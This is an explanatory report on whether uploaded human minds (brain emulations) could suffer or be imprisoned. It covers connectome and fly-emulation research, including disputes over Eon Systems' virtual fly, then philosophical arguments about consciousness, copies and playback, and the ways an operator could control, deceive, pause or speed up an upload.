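# Could uploaded minds be tortured or imprisoned, and who would be accountable?

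## What is an uploaded mind, and does one exist?

An uploaded mind, or upload, is a particular person's mind run as software from a detailed copy of that person's brain. Nobody has made one, but the goal has a technical literature that goes back to a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Philosophers and lawyers have begun to ask what would happen to an upload whose keeper was cruel, careless or able to profit from it. How practical that worry is depends on what an upload would consist of and how close anyone is to building one.

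A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's parts and their causal workings closely enough to behave as the brain does. The term covers models of worm and fly brains as well as human ones. An uploaded mind is an emulation of one identifiable human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, which matches a brain's outputs without reproducing its internal workings. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A chatbot that imitates a dead relative is therefore not an upload, even if the imitation is convincing.

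*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web edition of the same report, sets a minimum for calling a model an emulation. The model must cover nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses (the points where one neuron passes signals to another), distinguish between types of cell and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. Accuracy is measured separately, so a model can meet this minimum and still be a poor likeness of the brain.

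### From a brain to a running program

Mapping a brain at the level of single synapses starts after death and destroys the tissue. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, remove it, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron's branches from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes. Where they can, researchers also record the brain's activity while the animal is alive, because anatomy alone is not enough to show how each cell behaves.

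The product is a connectome, a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. FlyWire, a consortium based at Princeton, published the first connectome of a whole adult fly brain in October 2024. It covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) describes a connectome as a matrix in which the entry A(i, j) is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, positive if they excite the receiving cell and negative if they inhibit it.

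A connection matrix doesn't specify how neurons behave, so modellers have to add that themselves. They usually use the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a single point that adds up incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when its voltage crosses a threshold. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly brain this way in 2024, giving every neuron the same properties. They set the strength of the connection from j to i at W × A(i, j), with one value of W for the entire brain. To find W, they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second and adjusted W until a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum. The model's other values came from the map and from earlier laboratory measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model then got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. This is strong evidence that wiring reveals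 a good deal about function, at least in the feeding and grooming circuits where Shiu's team mostly tested the model.

To run the model, a computer recalculates the state of every neuron in small time steps. The last stage is connecting the model to a body, either robotic or simulated. Events in the body's surroundings activate the model's sensory neurons, its output neurons move the body, and the movement changes what the senses receive next. A human upload could see, hear and touch things only through an interface of this kind.

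### Original, copy and operator

The original is the biological person whose brain was scanned. With present methods, the original would be dead before the upload first ran. If someone invented a scanner that left the original alive, the original and the upload would exist at the same time. A copy is any further instance of an upload. It is identical at the moment of copying, then diverges as each instance receives different input and forms different memories. Philosophers dispute whether an upload would be the same person as the original. The survey by Zanichelli and colleagues covers neither that question nor consciousness.

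The operator is whoever controls the software and hardware the upload runs on. That could be a company, a hospital, a government, a relative or someone who stole the file.

Software can also exist without running. A stored file contains the data from which somebody could start an upload, namely the wiring, the cell properties and perhaps a saved state. Nothing in it changes. In a running upload, a computer uses those data to calculate each moment's activity from the moment before. An operator can pause the upload by halting the computation and saving the exact state of every cell. The next step can then follow a second or a century later, with no gap in the sequence. A paused upload and a file that nobody has ever started may look identical on a disk, but they differ in their history, because only the paused upload has activity that was interrupted. A backup of an upload that is still running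 elsewhere is a more awkward case, because starting it would create a copy and leaving it alone interrupts nobody.

### From the worm to the human brain

Neuroscientists are still working with small animals. The table is based on Zanichelli and colleagues, except for the mouse model, which comes from a May 2026 article by the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in Seattle.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Recorded at single-cell resolution | Models |
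|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, in about ten datasets | about half the neurons | 136 neurons driving a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete | part of the brain | whole brain with simplified cells |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | up to about 1 million neurons | a column of visual cortex, 230,000 neurons |
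| Human | about 86 billion | about 1 cubic millimetre, 0.00007% of the brain | very small volumes, in clinical settings | human-scale runs with simplified cells, as feasibility tests |

Even in the map of a cubic millimetre of human brain, proofreaders have fully checked only 104 neurons among about 16,000 identified cells.

The worm is the discouraging case, because biologists published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, and no model yet reproduces its full range of behaviour. Part of the reason is that neurons also release signalling molecules outside their synapses, so signals often take routes that the wiring does not predict. Randi and colleagues found such routes when they activated neurons with light and measured the response across 23,433 pairs. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, although nobody knows how much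 that matters for a model.

Data are scarce across the field. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Based on their scaling figures, predicting about two minutes of activity would require recordings from about 8,400 worms.

### Eon Systems' fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, released a video showing an animation of a flickering brain beside a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean dust from its antennae and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company also hopes to upload humans. In its announcement, Eon Systems (2026) described a successful human upload as one that "should feel like you", is "editable" and can run faster than real time.

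Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team joined parts that other researchers had already published: Shiu's brain model, a separate model of the fly's visual system and a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the system converts events such as contact with sugar into activity in sensory neurons, updates the brain model, reads a handful of "descending" neurons (which carry commands from brain to body) and passes the result to the body. Real flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons. The team chose the conversion between neural activity and movement partly by hand, and it calls the visual activity "somewhat decorative" because it hardly affects behaviour. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

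Critics focused on where the fly-like behaviour came from. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks after the video, points out that the brain model only issues commands like "go forward" or "turn left". Separate controllers, which other software had already trained to imitate real flies, produce the walking. In a real fly, the ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, does this work, but Eon's model doesn't have one. A three-line script (groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video.

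Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington tested this criticism by attaching a simulated worm connectome to a fly's body and using reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to fit an artificial network between the two. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the hybrid walked. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia Research Campus told the magazine that any random network connected to the body might do as well, and that without the details of Eon's method nobody could tell whether its fly was better than random. Brunton's hybrid shows that a fly's legs can move convincingly even with the wrong brain, so the video no longer counts as evidence. This does not prove that Eon's brain model contributes nothing, and Shiu's tests of that model on its own still stand.

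Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. Andregg's defence is that uploading comes in degrees. The essay objects that Shiu's 2024 model would then already have been a partial upload, as would any model built on real anatomy, and the word would no longer be useful. The stricter sense is the relevant one for this report, because an upload in that sense is a particular individual. Eon's fly doesn't represent any one fly, because its brain map, visual model and body came from different animals.

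### The complete fly maps and what they leave out

Two maps published in 2026 include the nerve cord that Eon's model lacks. In June a team led from Harvard Medical School and Princeton published the first complete connectome of an adult fly's brain and nerve cord together. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports the team's finding that local circuits near the legs, wings and other body parts often control behaviour without a single command centre in the brain. This makes the omission of the nerve cord look more serious.

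Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the second map, of a male fly's central nervous system, on 3 September. Google produced it with Janelia and others over about four years. The map comes from a single male, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. It covers about 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* gives a higher count, perhaps because one synapse in a fly usually feeds several receiving neurons and the higher count includes every pairing. Only two complete fly maps exist, so researchers cannot yet say how much wiring normally differs from one fly to another.

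Mineault calls the nerve cord a potential "game changer" for simulation, since modellers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles. He also says "we have not uploaded flies", though many online demonstrations built on the male map may suggest otherwise. A connectome gives the number of synapses but not the exact strength of each one, the delay before it acts or the electrical properties of the cells it connects. Electron microscopy also picks up very little chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse carries, and chemistry can change what a circuit does without changing the wiring.

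A connectome is a static map, so it also lacks rules for how connections strengthen, weaken or disappear with experience. Without such rules, a human emulation would presumably form no lasting new memories. A connectome also doesn't show what the neurons were doing at the moment of preservation. In Shiu's model, every cell is silent until somebody stimulates it, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that nobody had yet simulated a whole fly brain with its ordinary background activity.

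These gaps would probably matter more for a person than for a fly. Fly brains closely resemble one another and much of their function is built into the wiring, as Mineault explains, while much of the mammalian cortex's function comes from learning. An upload would have to preserve what the individual has learned.

### When a human emulation might be possible

A human brain has roughly 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly's nervous system and about 30 million times the volume of a fly's brain. Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. The project's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects about $1 per neuron by 2030 and puts the budget for a human map at $100 billion, excluding the computers needed to run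 an emulation.

Researchers using light and electrodes can record only a small part of a large living brain at single-cell resolution. More money would not solve this problem, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect the limit to hold for the foreseeable future. Builders of a human emulation would therefore have to infer how most cells behave from their shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably. Researchers plan to learn the rules linking structure to activity in worms, flies and fish, where they can measure both, and then apply them to larger brains.

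Forecasts vary widely, even for the fly. The Allen Institute reports estimates of three to eight years for full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish, and describes human emulation as a question of "when, not if", likely a few decades away. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that much of the fly neuroscience community had expected a fly emulation alone to take decades. At the optimistic end, The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, although the largest piece of mouse brain densely mapped so far is a cubic millimetre. Most of these dates come from people with a stake in the field. One of the 2025 report's authors works at the Allen Institute, and another, Shiu, holds equity in Eon.

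The Allen Institute says that until recently most scientists thought a human emulation was virtually impossible. Whether they were wrong depends largely on how much detail a faithful emulation needs, which experts still disagree about. If neurons, synapses and a moderate amount of chemistry are enough, the remaining obstacles are mainly cost, scale and inferring function from structure. If the states of individual molecules matter, an electron-microscope scan of a brain does not record the necessary information, and no later advance in computing could recover the person from it.

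## Could an uploaded mind suffer?

Even if we emulated a human brain perfectly, we might not know whether the emulation felt anything. In *What It's Like To Be A Worm*, the philosopher Ralph Stefan Weir treats sentience as a combination of consciousness, meaning there is something it is like to be the creature, and valence, the quality of feeling good or bad. Suffering requires both. Most of the dispute about uploads concerns consciousness, because a faithful copy of a human brain would include the circuits that make pain unpleasant.

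Asking an upload would not settle whether it can suffer. An emulation reproduces the causes of a person's complaints, so it would complain of a headache whether or not it felt pain.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role. On this view, pain is whatever state is normally caused by injury and in turn causes distress, complaint and attempts to escape. Activity in neurons plays that role in people, but something else could play it.

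The philosopher David Chalmers defends a related principle, organisational invariance, in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He describes a system's organisation by its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the input and the present states of all the components. Chalmers argues that two systems have the same experiences if they share these rules and are in corresponding states. The rules must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient. The principle therefore does not cover a crude emulation that behaves differently from the brain.

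His argument assumes the opposite and tries to derive something unbelievable:

1. Suppose a silicon system, Robot, has the same organisation as a conscious person but no experience, because silicon is the wrong material.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into Robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job.
3. Each replacement preserves the organisation, so the patient's behaviour and judgments never change.
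4. Experience must therefore either vanish suddenly at some point or fade along the way.
5. Sudden disappearance is implausible. One chip would extinguish a whole field of experience, a jump unlike anything in the known laws of nature.
6. Fading is implausible too, because it would leave a rational, conscious person systematically wrong about what he was feeling.
7. So Robot probably has the person's experiences after all.

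The argument depends most on its sixth step. Chalmers imagines Joe, a patient whose brain has been half replaced, at a basketball game. Joe talks about bright red uniforms but sees a faint pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a slight twinge. His reasoning is sound, yet he cannot discover his mistake. Chalmers accepts that this is logically possible. He argues only that we have no reason to think consciousness and judgment are so badly mismatched in the actual world.

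We may have such a reason, because Joe is an unusual case. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Joe's introspection is plainly failing. Chalmers can call Joe healthy only by defining health in terms of organisation, which begs the question. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, makes a similar point about a companion argument, in which a patient is switched back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon duplicate. He sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real change if what passes from the back of the brain to the front stays exactly the same. Our confidence in introspection comes from people with intact brains, and it may not extend to Joe.

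Mogensen himself challenges the fourth step. He supposes that an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only neural tissue can make up a brain, much as only H₂O can be water. There is no sharp limit to how much silicon a brain can contain before it stops being one. Halfway through the surgery, there is therefore no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience or none, but he never has a faded one. This escapes the dilemma only if experience depends on a brain-wide pattern rather than on local activity, which neuroscientists dispute. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, whose account of brain-wide activity Mogensen draws on, thinks a simulation of the right architecture could be conscious.

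Robot also differs from an upload in its hardware. Robot has a separate chip for each neuron, physically connected to its neighbours, while an ordinary computer stores the neurons' states as numbers in memory and its processors update them in batches. If memory cells can count as components, the upload may still have the brain's organisation. If only physical parts that act directly on one another count, Chalmers's argument could succeed for a silicon brain but fail for nearly every proposed upload.

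### The case for biology

John Searle, the best-known critic of the idea that a program could produce a mind, argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself in a room, following a rulebook so well that his written replies in Chinese passed for a native speaker's, even though he understood no Chinese. Some critics answered that a program should imitate the brain itself. Searle replied by describing a man opening and closing water pipes arranged like a Chinese speaker's neurons, and argued that this would not produce understanding either. He concluded that brains produce minds through their biological causal powers, and that a simulated brain lacks those powers, just as a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

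Chalmers replies that a hundred billion neurons would seem just as unlikely to produce a mind as the pipes do, if we didn't already know about them. Searle also never explained what the special powers were, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* Without an explanation, nobody can tell which features of a brain an engineer would have to reproduce.

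The neuroscientist Anil Seth has tried to fill that gap, most fully in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). In a computer, software is separate from hardware, so the same program can run on different machines. Seth argues that brains have no such division, because a neuron's signalling cannot be separated from its chemistry and the processes that keep it alive. He also thinks that emotion and the basic feeling of being alive arise from the brain's regulation of the body. This matters for whether an upload could suffer, because an upload has no metabolism to maintain and cannot starve.

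Seth takes seriously the possibility that consciousness depends on life, but he does not claim that this is proven. Every creature we know to be conscious is alive, yet life may not be necessary for consciousness. If an emulation also modelled hormones, metabolism and a body that could fail, Seth could object that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. He would then need to explain why actual metabolism matters once the model includes its entire influence on the brain.

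Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, implies that an upload on an ordinary computer would feel nothing, even if it behaved exactly like the original person. The theory equates consciousness with a physical system's integrated cause-and-effect structure and measures the amount as Φ, roughly how far the causal powers of the whole system exceed those of its parts taken separately. Each transistor in an ordinary computer affects only a few others at a time, so the machine counts as many small systems with very low Φ, whatever program it runs. Silicon hardware wired like a brain might still be conscious under the theory.

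A weakness of integrated information theory is that it counts some very simple systems as conscious. Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates, doing nothing useful, would have a higher Φ than a human brain. Tononi accepted the result and held that the grid would be conscious. Researchers also cannot calculate Φ for anything as large as a brain, which makes the theory hard to test on the systems that matter most.

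The evidence doesn't show which of these positions is right. Chalmers makes it hard to maintain that material alone matters, while Seth and Tononi give reasons to doubt that an ordinary computer running an emulation would preserve everything that matters. An upload might therefore be able to suffer, and the next question is what kind of computing would make that happen.

### From torture to playback

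In one puzzle, kidnappers scan John Smith's brain, torture him and then restore his body and brain to their earlier state, leaving no injury or memory. In the next version, they leave his body alone and repeatedly run a detailed ten-second simulation of his brain under torture. Then they save every time step to disk and load the steps into memory in order, each overwriting the last, without calculating anything. Next they encrypt the saved steps and lose the key. Finally they encrypt them with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data itself, so the computer only writes what amounts to random bytes.

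Torturing Smith is wrong even though he forgets it, and writing random bytes harms nobody. Each version seems to change only a technical detail, so it is hard to tell which change stops the act from being wrong.

For Searle, Seth and Tononi, suffering disappears as soon as an ordinary computer replaces the living brain. A functionalist has to draw the line later, but probably not at a second run of the same simulation, because the computer repeats exactly the work that made the first run objectionable. Playing back a recording of the simulation is different, because the recorded states don't cause one another as they did during the run. Changing one neuron during the run would have altered everything that followed, but if someone corrupted one recorded state, the next would load as before. The recording could be large (about an exabyte for ten seconds, at one byte for each of 100 trillion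 synapses and a thousand steps a second), but no part of it responds to any other.

In a paper on duplicated brains, Nick Bostrom, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, gives a reason to draw the line there. He considers a computer with faulty components that happen, by luck, to produce the right outputs. It passes through the same states as a working computer, but on one plausible account it has not carried out the computation, because its components were not responding to their inputs. A playback also reproduces the states without that response. On this reasoning, Smith suffered when the computer first calculated the states, not when they were played back. Playing them back for amusement may still be vicious, as collecting footage of real torture is.

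The line between simulating a mind and playing back a recording of one is less clear than it looks. A computer could toss a coin at every step to decide whether to calculate the next state or load it from disk, and its memory would hold the same sequence either way. Bostrom's treatment of unreliable machines suggests that experience might then come in degrees. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a harder objection in 1989. He argued that two machines could go through identical physical activity and differ only in idle parts, which would have acted had the inputs been different. If a simulation differs from a playback because it can respond to different inputs, those idle parts would determine whether Smith was in agony. That is hard to believe, and a functionalist who thinks a simulation can suffer but a playback can't has to explain it.

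Once the line is there, encrypting the stored steps makes no moral difference, because the suffering had already ended before any key was lost. That argument doesn't apply to a simulation that is encrypted while it runs. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Aaronson describes a version, which he credits to his former student Andy Drucker, in which a computer runs an encrypted simulation of someone's brain and the only key is in another galaxy. *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* starts with a case where the key is nearby and the encryption works like a virtual machine, an extra layer between program and hardware. If a digital mind is conscious without that layer, it is hard to see why adding it, or moving the key away, would end the experience. An upload could then suffer inside a computation that looked like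 noise to everyone outside.

### Are ten copies in pain ten times as bad?

If an operator runs ten identical copies of an upload through the same hour of agony, there may be ten hours of agony or only one. Bostrom calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication mainly by pointing to what Unification would imply. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain. Torturing someone would also be less serious if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed in a distant galaxy. In an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, nobody could add any pain.

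He also argues that Unification would undermine our trust in scientific measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin, but in a large enough universe, a few observers will measure 3.1 by chance. We trust our own reading because accurate observations vastly outnumber mistaken ones. Under Unification, each possible experience occurs only once, so we could no longer rely on that difference in numbers.

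The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, is more sympathetic to the other side. He imagines Alice, who is 21 and terminally ill. Scientists can scan her brain and give her a full simulated life, either once or N times, in isolated computers that receive identical inputs. They could instead give one life each to N different people. Kent distinguishes two intuitions against repeating Alice's life. "Replication inferiority" holds that N repeats are worth less than N different lives, while the stronger "replication futility" holds that the repeats add nothing. He finds it hard to escape the feeling that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less good than one with a billion different people. He notes that the philosopher Derek Parfit thought being divided into two people would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though it would double the years lived.

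Kent's argument concerns good lives, and much of it does not carry over to suffering. Variety may make a universe better, but it is hardly a reason to mind ten identical agonies less than ten different ones. Kent also argues that giving every life to one person is unfair because it leaves others with none, but this gives no reason to discount repeated lives when they are dreadful. Each copy feels its own pain, and the existence of the others does not relieve it.

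One of his considerations does apply to pain. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the processing might not matter. Kent points out that it is unclear how to count them, since one could imagine splitting every wire in a computer lengthwise and calling the result two computers. Bostrom uses the same example but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that an imaginary line down the middle of a wire changes nothing, because current would flow across it if one side were blocked. Inserting insulation creates two systems that could respond independently, and he thinks the second experience begins then.

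This helps with Aaronson's case of a computer that runs a simulated brain three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors. If the computer votes after every elementary operation, the three runs are never independent for long enough to support separate experiences. If it votes only at the end, Bostrom's view implies three sufferers. When components are unreliable or partly insulated, Bostrom is willing to count fractions of a mind, such as 0.85. Fractional minds are strange, though perhaps no stranger than a sharp boundary at some exact thickness of insulation.

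Duplication is therefore the safer view of suffering. Rejecting it would imply that an operator who repeats a painful run exactly, many times over, does no more wrong than one who runs it once. Copies that differed only by the shade of one pixel would also add almost nothing, if Kent is right that very small differences between lives cannot matter much to their value. In practice copies soon diverge, and few people would deny that different lives count separately.

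### Aaronson's doubts about restorable minds

Aaronson suggests that a conscious system may have to take part in the "arrow of time" by continually amplifying microscopic events into permanent, large-scale records. Quantum physics might make such a system impossible to copy exactly. Nobody knows whether this is true of brains. On this view, an upload run as an ordinary digital program would not be conscious, because anyone with access could copy it and restore it from a backup.

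The proposal would settle many of the puzzles about copies and encryption. Aaronson recognises that it also seems to permit torturing a program that begs for mercy. He answers that wrongs of this kind depend on irreversibility. If an operator can restore a program from backup, it is unclear what killing it would mean, and the operator might even rewind the computation and "untorture" it. He introduced the talk as "for entertainment purposes only" and says he does not know whether the view is correct.

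Aaronson's reasoning is more convincing about deletion than about pain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he argues that deleting an emulated person is at worst like damaging property if another copy exists, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder because it destroys something irreplaceable. Restoring a backup replaces what was deleted, but it does not undo an hour of agony, just as restoring John Smith did not undo his. Aaronson himself stresses that erasing every trace of an event would mean running physical history backwards, which an operator does not do by loading an old file.

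### What to do without knowing

Researchers may have to decide how to treat emulations long before anyone settles these arguments. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. Sandberg told Gizmodo that it may be best to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as the thing it copies. Under this principle, pinching an emulated mouse's tail is cruel if pinching a real mouse's tail is. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he recommends a "better safe than sorry" strategy.

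One reason for caution is that people have been wrong about who can suffer. Weir writes that before the 1980s, surgeons commonly operated on newborns without anaesthesia, partly because they assumed that babies did not feel meaningful pain. Practice changed in 1987, after physiological evidence and campaigns by mothers. Experts still disagree about which organisms are sentient. Edmund Rolls attributes sentience only to creatures with a brain region typical of primates, while Arthur Reber thinks bacteria may be sentient.

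Sandberg's rule could hinder useful research, however. One attraction of emulating animals is that scientists could run experiments without using live ones. If every run counts as another mouse, a team that restarts its model 10,000 times would be treated as having used 10,000 mice. Giving the model virtual painkillers would ruin a study of pain. Even if the software felt nothing, a small laboratory might abandon work that could have spared real animals.

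On a straightforward expected-value view, preventing an emulation's suffering is worthwhile when p × N × S is greater than C, where p is the probability that the emulation suffers, N the number of runs, S the harm if it does suffer and C the burden of prevention. Treating the emulation exactly like the animal means setting p at the value we would use for the animal. Critics can fairly ask for a lower p, given the arguments of Searle, Seth and Tononi. But a lower p makes little difference when N is large, or when the precaution is as easy as switching off the pain signals in a study of vision.

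It is also unclear whether the rule covers models that fall short of emulation, such as Eon's fly. An inaccurate emulation could be worse off than the animal it copies. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who has proposed a moratorium on research that risks creating artificial suffering, compared the first conscious machines to severely impaired infants who would feel their own defects. Someone who judged an emulation by analogy with a healthy animal would miss that kind of distress.

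The objection that good treatment would cost too much is much weaker for a human upload. We would owe the upload the treatment we already owe other people, and its suffering could be as great as any harm we know. An operator who found that treatment too expensive could decline to start the upload.

### Wrongs that need no pain

An upload that felt no pain, perhaps because its builders had removed the relevant circuits, might still be a conscious person who could think, remember and make plans. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* notes that on a broadly utilitarian view the capacity for pleasure and pain matters most to moral status, while on a broadly Kantian view rational capacities do. A painless upload with human reasoning would clearly have moral status on the Kantian view. An operator could wrong it by lying to it about where it was, forcing it to work or changing its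 loyalties without its agreement.

Domination is a wrong of this type. In the republican tradition of political philosophy, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and nothing would stop him. An upload whose operator can copy, reset or delete it is in much the same position, even if the operator never does any of these things. The operator's good intentions do not remove the domination. Consistent with this, *Sims and Vulnerability (2022)* argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of institutional design than of individual ethics.

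If an upload has no consciousness, it is much less clear that anyone can be wronged. A strict Kantian might say that rational agency is enough, though many would doubt that reasoning without any experience counts as rational agency. There are still other reasons not to mistreat the upload. Sandberg, quoted in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, discusses indirect theories, on which people owe animals nothing for the animals' own sake but have duties to humanity that affect how they treat animals. Someone who enjoys tormenting a perfect likeness of a person may become more willing to torment people.

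Using an upload in ways the original person never agreed to would also wrong that person, whether or not the upload could feel anything. Someone might agree to a scan in the hope of living on with her family, only for a company to run the upload as unpaid labour or sell copies to strangers. That would break a promise to her about how her brain, memories and private life would be used.

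## What could an operator do to an uploaded mind?

An upload's memories, feelings and perceptions would all be data on a computer, and anyone who controlled that computer could copy, change or delete them. Sandberg's 2014 paper on the ethics of emulation lists the resulting dangers. Anyone with access to the system could erase an emulation or alter its mental states. Its body would not be self-contained, so its survival would depend on hardware it might not control. People could also violate it in ways it would never detect, such as copying it illicitly.

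The philosopher Bartlomiej Chomanski quotes this list in *Sims and Vulnerability* and applies Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability to uploads. B is vulnerable to A if B lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from A, who is free to withhold it. An upload would need its operator even to have its next thought. Chomanski compares it to a very small child, except that it could have an adult's mind and the dependence might never end. He also treats vulnerability as a matter of degree. An upload would be less vulnerable if several independent operators could host it, or if rules limited what its operator could refuse.

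An operator could pause, copy, reset or delete an upload without knowing anything about the brain, because these are ordinary operations on a program and its files. Rewriting a belief or a feeling would be much harder, because it would take knowledge of neuroscience that nobody has.

### Controlling what it perceives

An operator would have more control over an upload's senses than a captor has over a living prisoner's, because the upload would receive only the input that a program sent to its sensory neurons. The operator could give it a comfortable room, total darkness or the nerve signals of a burned hand. Those signals would injure nothing and could continue for as long as the operator chose. Torturing a living person risks killing them, and the victim may pass out, which can cut the pain short. An upload would pass out only if the emulation reproduced whatever makes people pass out,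 and an operator might omit it.

Deception would be easier too. Captors already hood prisoners and lie to them about the date, but prisoners can still learn something from hunger, footsteps and daylight. An upload might have no source of information outside the operator's control. The operator could fake its release, introduce it to imitation relatives and listen to what it told them.

Convincing input is hard to produce, though. Even Eon's fly relied on links to its body that were partly chosen by hand, and a human upload's senses would be far harder to get right. A badly matched signal might feel like numbness or noise. An imitation wife would have to know what the real one knew. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* explains that an emulated brain would need an emulated body and surroundings to function properly, so the operator could not avoid these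 problems by supplying no world at all.

### Pausing it and changing its speed

A paused upload feels nothing, and it cannot tell afterwards that it was paused unless it learns the date. The closest medical equivalent is general anaesthesia, and Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, compare surviving as an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma. A pause can still do serious harm. Someone paused for 30 years might wake to find her parents dead and her children older than she is. An operator could also run an upload only during working hours, so that to the upload each shift seemed to begin the moment the last one ended.

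An operator could change the speed of an uploaded mind by calculating the same states faster or slower. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that subjective time is proportional to computing speed, so a computation that finishes in half the time produces the same experience. This proposition is hard to reject for anyone who thinks that the computation produces the experience.

A slowed upload would see the world rush past and might be unable to hold a conversation. A fast one would spend most of its time waiting. At a speed-up of 1,000, a visitor who took one minute to answer a question would keep the upload waiting for almost 17 hours, so an operator could isolate an upload without banning visitors. Sandberg has asked whether emulations would have "time-rate rights", meaning a right to run in real time so that they could deal with the rest of society. No one has comparable power over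 a person with a body, because a drug can make an hour feel longer but can't change how much time the person lives through.

An operator who ran an upload at a million times real-time speed could put it through 1,000 subjective years in about 8.8 hours (1,000 years is roughly 8.77 million hours). The computer would have to work a million times faster than it would to run the upload in real time.

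| Speed-up | Outside time for 1,000 subjective years | Operations per second, if real time takes 10¹⁵ | Outside time for each millisecond of brain activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 years | 10¹⁵ | 1 millisecond |
| 100 | 10 years | 10¹⁷ | 10 microseconds |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 10¹⁸ | 1 microsecond |
| 1,000,000 | 8.8 hours | 10²¹ | 1 nanosecond |

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching the brain's abilities in a brain-like way would take 10¹⁵ operations per second. Reproducing one person's brain in detail could take much more. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰, depending on how much biology the emulation must include.

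Current supercomputers are far from reaching the bottom row of the table. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The model took its large-scale wiring from brain scans but filled in individual synapses at random, so it did not reproduce any particular person's brain, and it could not learn. LineShine's theoretical peak is about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so reaching 10²¹ would take about 370 such machines running at their peak. Brain simulations run well below peak because processors have to exchange huge numbers of tiny messages and fetch data scattered across memory. This one sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, about 1% of the peak for the nodes it used.

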